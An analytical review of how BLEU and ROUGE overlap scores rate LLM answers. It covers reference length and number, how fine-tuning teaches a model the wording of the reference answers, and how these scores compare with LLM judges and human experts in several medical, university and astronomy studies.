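The same models scored very differently on single-word BLEU in two studies of similar Reddit questions. In February 2026, four months before *RECOM*, the same team published *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), which drew questions from the same pool. It used a single reference per question, Llama-3.1-8B's summary of the replies. Four models scored between 0.6 and 7.6 on single-word BLEU and between 6.9 and 13.2 on ROUGE-L. *RECOM* also tested two of these models. Mistral-7B's single-word BLEU score rose from 6.2 in February to 21.7 in June, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 7.6 to 22.0.

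In one of the February examples, the question asks for the strangest unsolved mystery. The reference lists the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass and the Bermuda Triangle, among others. Gemma-2-9B names the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which is a good answer, but it scores 0.27 out of 100. It would have had a better chance of matching a reference if it had been compared with dozens of actual replies.

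The references changed in style as well as number. A summary that begins "Replies highlighted varied preferences" does not read like an answer, and it may also be much longer. Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.6 on single-word BLEU but 9.1 on ROUGE-1. Because the brevity penalty lowers BLEU but not ROUGE, this gap suggests that the summaries were several times as long as the model's answers.

The June data allow a cleaner comparison because Krishnappa and colleagues also averaged each answer's scores over all the replies. This average is the expected score if the evaluator picks one reply at random as the reference. Mistral-7B's single-word BLEU was 7.4 on average and 21.7 against the closest reply. Having many replies to choose from, 14 for the median question, therefore tripled the score of the same answers. It also tripled the score of the shuffled answers, from 5.6 to about 17, so real answers scored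 only about 1.3 times as much as shuffled ones under either method.

The choice between the closest reply and the average reply also changed the model ranking:

| Model | Average words per answer | ROUGE-1 F1, closest reply | ROUGE-1 F1, average reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 23.7 | 6.5 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 25.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 23.3 | 8.3 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 22.2 | 8.1 |
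| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 23.4 | 8.7 |

The two models with the shortest answers ranked first and second when scored against the closest reply, but last and second to last against the average one. A very short answer such as "World of Warcraft" can match an equally short reply almost exactly, but shares nothing with most of the others. The score differences are small, but both comparisons used the same answers, replies and formula. Krishnappa and colleagues recommend reporting the ratio of answer length to reference length, and adding length-adjusted scores when it is above two.

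### Where overlap scores do well

Overlap scores do much better in some recent results. For *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with two answers and the user's vote between them. They had strong language models write reference answers, then checked how often the user had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU. With five references, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, which is a language model trained on human preferences to score answers, reached 76.7%. Always choosing the longer answer reached 65.1%.

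The references had to be good. A single one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o was enough for more than 72% agreement, but references by a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave only 60.9%, worse than going by length. The references also had to be similar in length to the answers. Across the models that wrote them, agreement tended to fall as the difference in length grew, with a correlation of −0.78. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest of these models, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers and gave 69.5%.

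Chang and colleagues suggest that in long texts the unmatched n-grams outweigh the informative ones. BLEU's brevity penalty may be another cause. If the reference is 4.5 times as long as an answer, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.03. For an answer 20% longer, the factor is 0.06, which doubles the score, so BLEU comes close to measuring length.

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used human-written references. They collected 438 instructions of eleven kinds and paired answers from 32 models with answers from a fixed opponent, Llama-3.1-405B. They chose equal numbers of longer and shorter answers so that a preference for length could not help any method. Four people compared each of the 1,752 pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each method agreed with the majority of three of them, and the last column gives that percentage for the fourth person.

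| Task | ROUGE | GPT-4 as judge | Llama-3.1-70B as judge | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 52.4 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 62.6 |
| Summarization | 55.0 | 53.3 | 68.0 | 63.4 |
| Open questions | 57.3 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 59.5 |
| Questions about a given text | 70.3 | 54.8 | 64.8 | 71.9 |
| Fact checking | 70.3 | 56.3 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| All eleven tasks | 60.3 | 59.4 | 66.2 | 67.0 |

Overall, ROUGE did slightly better than GPT-4 as a reference-free judge and clearly worse than Llama-3.1-70B. Choosing at random gave 48.2%. Of the eleven tasks, ROUGE's agreement was highest on rewriting, fact checking and questions about a given text, at about 70%. It was lowest on classification, at 50.0%, followed by brainstorming, where almost any sensible answer is acceptable. On open questions, ROUGE was close to the better judge and to the fourth person, but picking the shorter answer did better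 than all three, at 61.6%.

Neither set of tasks closely resembles expert questions. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users. Lyu and colleagues' annotators had at least a bachelor's degree but no particular expertise in the subjects, and a typical open question was whether tomatoes contain MSG. The people who preferred an answer may not have known whether it was right. These results still show that overlap with a good reference can be informative about quality, at least on some kinds of task.

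Chang and colleagues also trained models to raise their BLEU. In their method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes answers like those that scored above the group's average more likely. After training on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks judged by GPT-4.1-mini rose from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with the reward model gave 45.9, and training with random scores gave 35.3. Two of the authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other model's in 67.5% of cases, and the second author did in 52.5%.

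The part of this study closest to expert questions used prompts from AskHistorians, a history Q&A forum. A program split the answers into claims and checked them against web search results. The BLEU-trained model did better than the one trained with the reward model and the one fine-tuned directly on the reference answers. But the program checked only whether the claims were true, not whether they answered the question.

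Other teams have had mixed results with ROUGE. In *Shaping Explanations* (2025), three LLM judges compared explanations by models trained with different rewards. The ratings imply that the model trained on ROUGE would beat the baseline about 56% of the time, but lose to a model trained on similarity of meaning about 57% of the time.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, found that training on ROUGE-L made answers worse. They used datasets with longer answers, including ELI5, and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers from 1 to 5. The average grade fell from 3.59 to 3.37 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 3.21 to 2.62 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

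The two training studies differ in more than the choice of BLEU or ROUGE-L. Chang and colleagues mostly started from models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, which had a lot to gain from any decent example. Li and colleagues started from finished chat models, and their references were Reddit replies, web documents and the output of an older OpenAI model. When they fine-tuned the larger model directly on those references, its grade dropped further, to 2.59. By GPT-4's standards, the references were probably worse than what the model could already write, so moving closer to them made its answers worse.

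## How training on a domain teaches a model the wording of the reference

Developers usually tune a model on a specialist field by training it to reproduce example answers rather than to raise BLEU or ROUGE. If the same person or model wrote both the examples and the test's reference answers, overlap scores go up anyway, because the tuned model learns the writer's usual length, format and stock phrases along with the facts. Overlap scores count all of these, while an LLM judge asked whether an answer is correct should count only the facts.

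### What fine-tuning changes

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To fine-tune it, a program feeds it a question and a training answer and checks how much probability it gave to each token of that answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *When Metrics Disagree*, give the standard formula for the quantity that training reduces, called the loss:

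Loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and P is the probability the model assigns to that token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which makes the exact wording of the training answers more probable.

Suppose one training answer is "the drug prolongs the QT interval and should be stopped". After "the drug", the untuned model might give "lengthens" a probability of 0.5, "prolongs" 0.2 and "shortens" 0.1. The third word contributes −ln 0.2 = 1.61 to the summed loss. If training raises "prolongs" to 0.3, the contribution falls to 1.20. The drop is the same whether the extra 0.1 comes from "shortens", which is medically wrong, or from "lengthens", which is also correct. Like the overlap scores, the loss doesn't account for which words carry the meaning.

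A small gain in matching single words produces a proportionally larger gain in matching phrases. If a model's chance of producing the next word of the reference rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its chance of producing the next four rises from 0.06 to 0.13, under the simplifying assumption that the words are independent. Tuning should therefore raise BLEU, which depends on runs of up to four words, by a larger factor than ROUGE-1. When Ahrens and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 70B on electrocardiography, its ROUGE-1 F1 rose by 11%, its ROUGE-2 F1 by 24% and its BLEU by 34%.

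The model also learns when to stop, because each training answer ends with a marker that the model has to predict like any other token. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tuned three small models on 9,600 question-answer pairs from biomedicine or energy engineering, with answers averaging about 30 tokens. Afterwards, the median reply to general instructions unrelated to either field fell from 190 words to 20. When asked to write a letter urging a friend to vote, one model wrote 155 words before tuning and only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." afterwards.

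A model can learn the facts without becoming so terse. Shi and colleagues also trained models in a way that kept each one close to its own earlier answers to general instructions. Those models learned roughly as many new facts as the others, and their replies to general instructions stayed close to the original length.

Tuned models don't always copy the length of their training answers. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a tuned model answered questions about the AI company Lamini and its software. Its answers were longer than the expected answers and used more specialist words, with 2.36 per answer compared with 1.58.

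### Facts or only style?

Some researchers argue that fine-tuning teaches style and almost nothing else. An experiment by Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, seems to support this. They taught Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ten tones, from formal to sarcastic, using 500 to 700 example exchanges for each. Another model could then match the answers to the right tone 96% of the time. They also trained Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about events too recent for it to know, but it answered only 11% of the questions about them correctly.

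But the two tasks also differed in format, since the tone examples were question-answer pairs, like the test, while the facts came in long articles. In about 4,000 further training runs, Zhao and colleagues found that question-answer pairs taught facts much better than articles did, and that facts about the real world were not much harder to teach than facts about a persona the model should adopt.

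The training method may also matter. Most small teams use LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that W = W₀ + BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 W₀ holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with a width of 16 together hold only 131,000. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that LoRA training mainly changed how each sentence begins, and suggests that it adds no new knowledge. Ahrens and colleagues also used LoRA, but they trained matrices 256 wide on question-answer pairs, and their models did learn facts.

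### The electrocardiography study

Ahrens and colleagues converted medical literature on electrocardiography to plain text, divided it by chapter and gave it to Llama 3.3 70B, a general model from Meta. They prompted it to act as a professor and write exam questions with free-text answers, using only the text supplied. They used about 80% of the question-answer pairs from each document for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Llama therefore wrote both the answers used to tune the models and the test answers, with the same prompt and often from the same document.

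The team tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on these pairs and compared them with the untuned versions, with the untuned versions plus retrieval from the same literature, and with Claude Sonnet 3.7. The table combines the overlap scores from the main text with the precision and recall from the appendix. Its last column is recall divided by precision. Both have the number of matching words on top, so dividing one by the other leaves the length of the answer relative to the reference. (The result is approximate, because the published figures are averages over many answers.)

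| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | Answer length ÷ reference length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, tuned | 0.129 | 0.427 | 0.429 | 0.475 | 1.1 |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 0.120 | 0.406 | 0.404 | 0.460 | 1.1 |
| Llama 70B | 0.096 | 0.385 | 0.331 | 0.535 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.069 | 0.366 | 0.325 | 0.490 | 1.5 |
| Llama 8B | 0.079 | 0.354 | 0.290 | 0.525 | 1.8 |
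| Llama 8B with retrieval | 0.076 | 0.348 | 0.286 | 0.516 | 1.8 |
| Llama 70B with retrieval | 0.062 | 0.256 | 0.167 | 0.549 | 3.3 |

The two tuned models wrote answers about as long as the references, and the other five wrote 1.5 to 3.3 times as much. The tuned models had the lowest ROUGE-1 recall of the seven. Their answers contained fewer of the reference's words than Claude's did, and fewer than the same models' answers before tuning. They still came first and second on F1 because they wrote so little else. The 70B model with retrieval had the highest recall.

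Length does not account for the whole gain. The tuned 70B model's answers were about a third shorter than the untuned model's, but its ROUGE-2 recall was almost the same (0.273 against 0.277). It matched fewer of the reference's words, but a larger share of them appeared in the same pairs as in the reference. Dividing ROUGE-2 recall by ROUGE-1 recall roughly measures this, giving 0.57 and 0.56 for the two tuned models, 0.52 for the untuned 70B model, 0.49 for the untuned 8B model and 0.47 for Claude. Longer answers lower this ratio because they match more words like "the" by chance, but Claude had the lowest ratio even though its answers were shorter than those of both untuned Llama models.

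Claude's low figure may be partly due to which model wrote the references. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found in a translation study that each language model has characteristic n-grams, which give it an advantage when it is tested on text it wrote. Llama 3.3 70B and the Llama 3.1 models belong to one family, so even the untuned ones may have had an advantage. The untuned 8B model beat Claude on BLEU and ROUGE-2, though it came last with the LLM judge. Krishnappa and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their February study, where Llama-3.1-8B had the highest BLEU against its own summaries. The evidence is thin, however, because Mistral-7B beat Llama on ROUGE in that study, and the effect in the translation study was minimal in widely used languages, which would include English.

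### Equal knowledge, unequal overlap

The 8B model best shows whether the extra overlap came from wording or knowledge, because the team improved it in two ways, by tuning and by retrieval. A multiple-choice test measured what the model could answer when wording hardly mattered. Llama 3.3 70B wrote these questions too, and a cardiologist checked 534 of them.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple-choice accuracy | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU | Rank with LLM judge |
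|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 73.0% | 0.354 | 0.079 | 7 |
| With retrieval | 85.0% | 0.348 | 0.076 | 5 (tied) |
| Tuned | 84.3% | 0.406 | 0.120 | 5 (tied) |

Tuning and retrieval both added about 12 percentage points of accuracy, and the judge ranked the two versions equally. But tuning raised BLEU by half, while retrieval lowered it slightly. If better knowledge alone had raised overlap with the reference, retrieval should have raised it too.

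Overlap can still reflect correct content. Chang and colleagues compare two answers to the question of whether a financial adviser who promises a 200% return in a year is committing fraud. One scored 8.7 on BLEU and the other 2.7. They attribute the gap to the higher-scoring answer having both the required format and the right verdict. Ahrens and colleagues read the tuned models' overlap scores as confirming that the models had acquired knowledge. They consider the scores more robust because BERTScore, which compares meaning as well as wording, gave nearly the same order. But they also warn that BLEU and ROUGE can reveal a learned style without proving superior knowledge. The warning seems the better reading, because BERTScore used the same reference answers and so was not an independent check.

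### What the judge and the cardiologist preferred

DeepSeek R1, a model from another company, judged each answer to 417 questions as correct or incorrect. A human expert had checked and corrected these question-answer pairs, and none had been in the training data. The judge also received the passage from which Llama had generated the question, which made it a reference-guided judge. It ranked Claude above the tuned 70B model. It also marked about 50 more answers correct from the tuned 8B model than from its untuned version, so its results agreed with the overlap scores that tuning had helped, but differed on how the tuned models compared with the other models.

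A cardiologist then wrote 50 new questions and rated the answers as correct, correct but incomplete, partially incorrect or incorrect. Ten questions asked for facts, much like the training pairs. Claude and the 8B model with retrieval answered all ten correctly, and the 70B model with retrieval gave one incomplete answer. The tuned models did as well as their untuned versions or better, and never gave a completely incorrect answer.

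The other forty questions asked for lists or for relationships between findings. Claude, both models with retrieval and the untuned 70B model tied for first. The tuned models did slightly worse than before tuning and gave more completely incorrect answers. Ahrens and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the training pairs. They call the forty questions semantically more complex, citing an average Flesch reading-ease score of 21.9, against 30.3 for the training data, but that formula measures only the length of words and sentences. The tuned models had also learned to answer briefly, which may have hurt them on questions that call for a list.

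| Model | Overlap rank | Judge rank | Cardiologist rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, tuned | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 2 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 70B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 8B | 5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Llama 8B with retrieval | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 70B with retrieval | 7 | 3 | 1 |

(The overlap and cardiologist ranks are medians over several scores or question sets, and models share a rank if the bootstrap found no difference.)

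Spearman's correlation with the cardiologist's ranking is −0.55 for overlap and +0.54 for the judge. With only seven models, either figure could be due to chance, and the rankings come from different sets of questions. The 70B model with retrieval ranked last on overlap but joint first with the cardiologist. Its answers to the generated questions were 3.3 times as long as the references, and at that length even a perfect answer can score at most 0.47 on ROUGE-1 F1. Its BERTScore was also close to zero, at 0.02 against 0.29 to 0.39 for the other models, so the format of its answers may have been unusual in ways other than length.

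An expert reviewed 20 verdicts by the judge, DeepSeek R1. All 13 answers it had called correct were correct. Of the seven it had called incorrect, three were incorrect, three were correct and one was partially correct. The expert therefore agreed with 80% of the verdicts, and the judge was too strict in the other four. But even if one in six of the answers it passed were wrong, a sample of 13 would contain no wrong answers about one time in eleven. All 20 answers also came from a single tuned 8B model, so we can't tell from this check whether the judge was equally strict with Claude. If it was stricter with the tuned models, they deserved a higher rank than it gave them.

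### The clinical dialogue study

Sun and colleagues also found that tuning raised overlap, but their evidence that an LLM judge disagreed is much weaker than their title suggests. The paper is dated April 2024, although they posted it in 2026, and both its models and its judge are old. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on a dataset of 5,000 patient-doctor exchanges. In the abstract they call these authentic transcripts, but in their description of the data they say that ChatGPT wrote them using a disease database, which means ChatGPT wrote both the training answers and the reference answers.

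The team held back 120 exchanges and dropped those with truncated or failed outputs, which left 84 for the overlap scores. GPT-4 graded, on a scale of 1 to 5, the answers to 20 randomly chosen queries without knowing which model wrote them.

| Score | Untuned | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.0033 | 0.0216 | 0.004 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.182 | 0.221 | 0.007 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.016 |
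| ROUGE-L | 0.170 | 0.206 | 0.010 |
| METEOR | 0.100 | 0.123 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4: accuracy | 2.80 | 2.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4: comprehensiveness | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4: helpfulness | 3.25 | 3.15 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4: relevance | 2.75 | 2.60 | 0.69 |

The tuned model's BLEU score rose by 549%, but it started near zero and reached only about 2 on the 100-point scale. The shuffled answers in *RECOM*, which had more references to match, scored not much lower.

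The sample outputs show where some of the new overlap may have come from. One patient complains of a hoarse voice. The reference begins, "It is possible that you have a vocal cord polyp", and then recommends tests. The untuned model lists common causes, starting with viral infections. The tuned model writes, "it's possible that you have a vocal cord lesion". It has learned to open with a tentative diagnosis, and it shares a run of words with the reference before any medical content. It then makes up the patient's reply and continues the conversation, which neither a patient nor a judge would find useful.

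GPT-4 gave the untuned model higher average grades on all four criteria, but the differences were tiny. On accuracy, the untuned model totaled 56 points over 20 cases and the tuned model 53. If Sun and colleagues used an ordinary t-test, the 95% interval for the difference in average accuracy grade runs from about 0.9 points against the tuned model to 0.6 in its favor. The comparison could therefore have missed a real improvement or a real decline.

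The overlap scores also came from a larger sample. If the same differences had come from 20 exchanges instead of 84, the p-values for the five overlap scores would have been roughly 0.16 to 0.33, and none would have been significant. The study therefore shows that tuning a model on ChatGPT's answers brings its answers closer to ChatGPT's. It does not show that GPT-4 preferred the untuned model. No clinician rated the answers, and the study does not support the suggestion that GPT-4 was rewarding conversational flow over clinical precision.

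Other studies report similar gains in overlap. In *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs* (2025), tuning more than doubled average BLEU on open-ended questions.

### When the shared source is wrong

In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025), fine-tuning raised a model's BLEU and ROUGE-L scores, but an LLM judge preferred the untuned model. Hosen tuned Mistral-7B to advise students who want to study abroad. Gemini 1.0 Pro had written all 2,676 conversations in the dataset, following a prompt that required headings and a closing "Action Steps" section. On 50 held-out prompts, BLEU rose from 5.71 to 9.05 on the 100-point scale, and ROUGE-L rose from 0.194 to 0.213. A judge from the Claude Sonnet family, blinded to which model wrote each answer, chose the untuned model on 46% of prompts and the tuned one on 18%, with the rest tied. The tuned model's average accuracy was 0.40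 points lower on a scale from 0 to 3 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.62).

Hosen then checked disputed claims against official sources and found four factual errors that only the tuned model had made. For example, it wrote that international students in Australia qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance, after six months. They generally don't, and must buy private cover to keep their visa. A training answer contains the same error, but with a waiting period of 12 months. Hosen also found errors like the other three in the training data.

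The count of four errors to none exaggerates the gap between the models, because Hosen looked only at prompts on which the judge had already given them different accuracy scores, and the judge had favored the untuned model on 16 of those 18. But the errors are real. In a random sample of 40 training answers, the judge found clear errors in 11, or in 16 if less certain cases count. Gemini wrote the reference answers in the same way, so a similar share of them is probably wrong. When a reference is wrong, an answer that repeats its mistake will get a higher overlap score than one that corrects it.

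### Changing who writes the reference

If tuned models score well because they have learned one writer's habits, their advantage should shrink when the references come from another source. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) contains a natural test of this. It compares GPT-3 with T0 on 500 articles from each of four news summary datasets. T0 had been trained on many tasks, including three of those datasets.

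| Dataset | In T0's training data? | ROUGE-L, T0 | ROUGE-L, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Yes | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| Daily Mail | Yes | 34.0 | 28.1 |
| XSum (BBC) | Yes | 35.8 | 20.6 |
| Newsroom | No | 21.4 | 22.2 |

T0 led by 4 to 15 points on the datasets it had trained on and trailed slightly on the one it had not. This pattern is what we would expect if T0 had learned the wording of the references, but the datasets also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment.

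Readers also disagreed with the overlap scores. Goyal and colleagues paid participants to compare summaries of 100 new CNN articles and 100 new BBC articles. GPT-3's summary was the favorite for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles. BRIO, a model tuned separately on each style of summary, was the favorite for 36% of the CNN articles and 20% of the BBC articles. Yet on older articles, BRIO had beaten GPT-3 by about 7 ROUGE-L points for CNN and 20 for BBC.

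The XSum references are an extreme case of unusual reference text, because nobody wrote them as summaries. A program removed the first sentence of each BBC article and used it as the summary of the rest, so a reference can contain details that the remaining text doesn't. Models tuned on these pairs learn to add details that aren't in the text they summarize, and participants who disliked BRIO's BBC summaries often complained of misleading or incorrect information.

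*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) replaced these references with summaries by freelance writers. ROUGE-L correlated negatively with human ratings of the summaries' faithfulness to the article when it used the original references. The correlation became much more positive with the new references, although the formula and the systems' summaries were the same.

The equivalent test for a domain-tuned model would use answers that specialists wrote without seeing the training data. The expert in the electrocardiography study corrected 537 question-answer pairs, but Llama had generated those pairs, and correcting a fact leaves most of the wording in place.

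## Testing the explanation against knowledge, forgetting and model strength

If tuning raises overlap by teaching a model the wording of the references, the model's answers may be no better, and a judge that rates a general model higher may be right. The same scores could also occur if the tuned model learned facts that the judge fails to credit, if tuning damaged the model, if the general model is so much stronger that tuning cannot make up the difference, or if the judge favors the way general models write.

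More than one of these can be true at once, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The tuned model copies the references' wording | Overlap rises if training answers and references share a source, and not otherwise |
| The judge misses what the model learned | The tuned model improves on questions with fixed answers, and human experts rate it higher than the judge does |
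| Tuning damaged the model | Experts and judges rate it below its own untuned version |
| The general model is stronger | The tuned model beats its own untuned version but loses to the other model |
| The judge favors a style | Human experts, or a judge from another company, reverse the ranking |

The electrocardiography study fits the fourth row, since tuning raised the judge's scores but not enough to beat Claude. The second row may also partly apply, because the judge was sometimes too strict.

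### University questions

*Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs* (August 2025) introduced PolyBench, a set of 24,883 questions about a university. Of these, 5,387 are open-ended, and the rest have fixed answers that a program can mark. The researchers tuned several models in two steps, first on text about staff, courses and departments, then on question-answer pairs from FAQ pages and public forums. Five domain experts rated 100 randomly sampled answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, conciseness and correctness. No LLM judge took part, so an LLM judge's biases cannot explain the ratings.

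The table shows the results for two models before and after tuning, and for GPT-4. BLEU-2 is a version of BLEU that uses only unigrams and bigrams.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | BLEU-2 | Correctness, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 35.4% | 0.19 | 3.53 |
| LLaMA3-8B with retrieval | 75.8% | 0.35 | 3.27 |
| LLaMA3-8B, tuned | 40.4% | 0.28 | 2.62 |
| LLaMA3-8B, tuned, with retrieval | 80.3% | 0.43 | 2.74 |
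| GLM4-9B | 36.4% | 0.19 | 3.58 |
| GLM4-9B with retrieval | 77.6% | 0.31 | 3.30 |
| GLM4-9B, tuned | 44.0% | 0.28 | 2.84 |
| GLM4-9B, tuned, with retrieval | 90.0% | 0.44 | 2.99 |
| GPT-4 | 56.8% | 0.29 | 3.12 |
| GPT-4 with retrieval | 78.3% | 0.36 | 3.14 |

Tuning raised LLaMA3-8B's BLEU-2 by nearly half, while the experts' correctness rating fell by 0.91. Their helpfulness rating fell further, from 3.70 to 2.41. Across the eighteen combinations of model and prompt the experts rated, the correlation between BLEU-2 and correctness is −0.52.

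If the 100 rated answers cover all eighteen combinations, each average comes from only five or six answers, and a fall of 0.91 could be chance. But the experts rated both tuned models lower than the untuned ones on every criterion and with every prompt. Average correctness across the two models and three prompts fell from 3.46 to 2.79, which would be unlikely to happen by chance even with about 33 answers in each group.

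After tuning, the models knew slightly more about the university. Their multiple-choice accuracy rose by 5 to 8 percentage points, from a level not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Yet human experts still judged their open-ended answers less correct. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only an LLM judge would overlook what the models had learned.

Tuning may have lowered the experts' ratings by damaging the models. *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs* attributes the 31% of automatic results that got worse after tuning to forgetting. Most of these were on questions with several right answers, but LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on yes-or-no questions with retrieval also fell, from 89% to 79%. Forgetting may not fully explain the lower ratings, however, because the experts also marked down GLM4-9B, which improved on almost everything when it had retrieval. Another possibility is that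 the models learned to write like forum users, whose posts may be casual, partial or out of date. The experts did not rate the forum answers, which would have tested this.

GPT-4 scored well above the two small models on multiple-choice questions without retrieval, yet the experts rated its answers less correct than theirs. Either the sample of five or six answers per model was too small, or the experts were rewarding something other than university facts.

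### Why retrieval raised BLEU here

Retrieval slightly lowered the 8B model's overlap scores in the electrocardiography study, but here it raised LLaMA3-8B's BLEU-2 from 0.19 to 0.35, more than tuning did.

LLaMA3-8B wrote the questions and reference answers for 2,726 of the open-ended items, about half, from department documents. Retrieval searched documents of the same kind, so a model that copies from a retrieved passage may be copying the text behind the reference. Copying would produce longer matching runs of words, and retrieval raised LLaMA3-8B's BLEU-2 by 81% but its BLEU-4, which also counts runs of three and four words, by 137%. Tuning raised them by similar amounts, 47% and 53%. LLaMA3-8B also gained more BLEU-2 from retrieval than any of the other six models, as we might expect given that it wrote about half of the references.

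But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the electrocardiography references also came from the literature that retrieval searched. The difference more likely lies in the kind of facts the answers need. An untuned model was trained on plenty of cardiology and can explain an electrocardiogram in its own words. It must retrieve a department's application deadline or the name of its laboratory, and there is only one way to write these. The published BLEU scores combine all three sources of open-ended questions. Separate scores for the department questions and the forum questions would show how much of the gain came from copying.

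Retrieval also raised BLEU less on FiQA, a finance dataset. Llama 3.1 8B's BLEU-2 score rose from 0.046 without retrieval to 0.054 with it.

### Astronomy olympiad questions

*Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, September 2026) allows a cleaner test, because its references come from neither the tuned models' makers nor a language model. It uses problems and official solutions from ten years of a US astronomy olympiad. One problem is to calculate how large an atom would be if only gravity held a neutron and an electron together. Fourteen models answered 204 questions that needed no image. GPT-5 compared each answer with the official solution and gave it 1 point if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if incorrect.

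Across the models, ROUGE-L correlates with the judge's score at +0.68 and BLEU at −0.60. The two overlap scores are almost uncorrelated with each other, at −0.13 using the published averages for the fourteen models.

BLEU's negative correlation with the judge's scores comes mostly from a difference between model families. Seven of the models are Llama models or tuned versions of them, and they scored between 0.0167 and 0.0224 on BLEU. The other seven, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 0.0114 and 0.0161, though for four of them the published BLEU also covers 96 questions with images. The three models the judge rated highest are all in this lower-scoring group. Within the Llama group, the correlation between BLEU and the judge's scores is +0.58, but seven models are too few to prove much.

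All of these BLEU scores are tiny, so very few long word sequences matched the references, and small differences in format could determine the ranking. Length may be one such difference. The prompt asked for a concise answer with only essential reasoning, while the references are worked solutions, and BLEU's brevity penalty sharply lowers the scores of short answers.

### Each tuned model and its general counterpart

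Three of the fourteen models had extra training in astronomy. Lama and colleagues compare each with a general model of similar size:

| Tuned model | General model | Judge: tuned, general | BLEU: tuned, general | ROUGE-L: tuned, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstroSage 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.333, 0.260 | 0.0204, 0.0224 | 0.197, 0.206 |
| AstroSage 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.100, 0.017 | 0.0167, 0.0187 | 0.128, 0.131 |
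| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.083, 0.120 | 0.0208, 0.0209 | 0.140, 0.176 |

AstroSage 70B received 15 more points from the judge than Llama 3.1 70B over the 204 questions, but scored lower on both overlap measures. Unlike in the electrocardiography study, the judge's scores showed an improvement that the overlap measures did not.

If the judge scores of the two 70B models are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to 0.16, so the improvement is likely but not certain. AstroSage 8B's lead is less impressive than it looks because its counterpart is not labeled "Instruct", which marks a version trained to follow instructions, and scored half as much as a 1-billion-parameter model with that label. AstroSage 8B scored slightly lower than Llama 3 8B Instruct.

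If the wording explanation is right, training on text by other writers should not raise overlap, and the developers' descriptions of their data fit that condition. For the 70B model, *AstroMLab 4* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025) lists about 250,000 research preprints, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles, textbooks, general web pages and several instruction sets, including question-answer pairs on astronomy. *AstroMLab 2* (2024) describes the original AstroLLaMA data as text from research preprints only. Neither paper lists olympiad solutions among the training data.

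They do not rule them out either. For the 8B model, de Haan, Ting and colleagues added five datasets collected by hand from the web, which *AstroMLab 3* (2024) does not name. The olympiad problems are public, and Lama and colleagues warn that the web text used to train any of the models may have included them. But a model that had memorized the solutions should have scored higher on overlap, and the tuned models did not.

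### Knowledge and problem-solving

A separate test shows what AstroSage gained from its training. De Haan and colleagues gave 119 models 3,846 multiple-choice questions based on astronomy review articles, which they had kept out of AstroSage's training data. Most models did no better when allowed to reason before answering, so the test seems to measure mainly recall.

| Model | Multiple-choice recall | Olympiad score, GPT-5 as judge |
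|---|---|---|
| AstroSage 70B | 89.0% | 0.333 |
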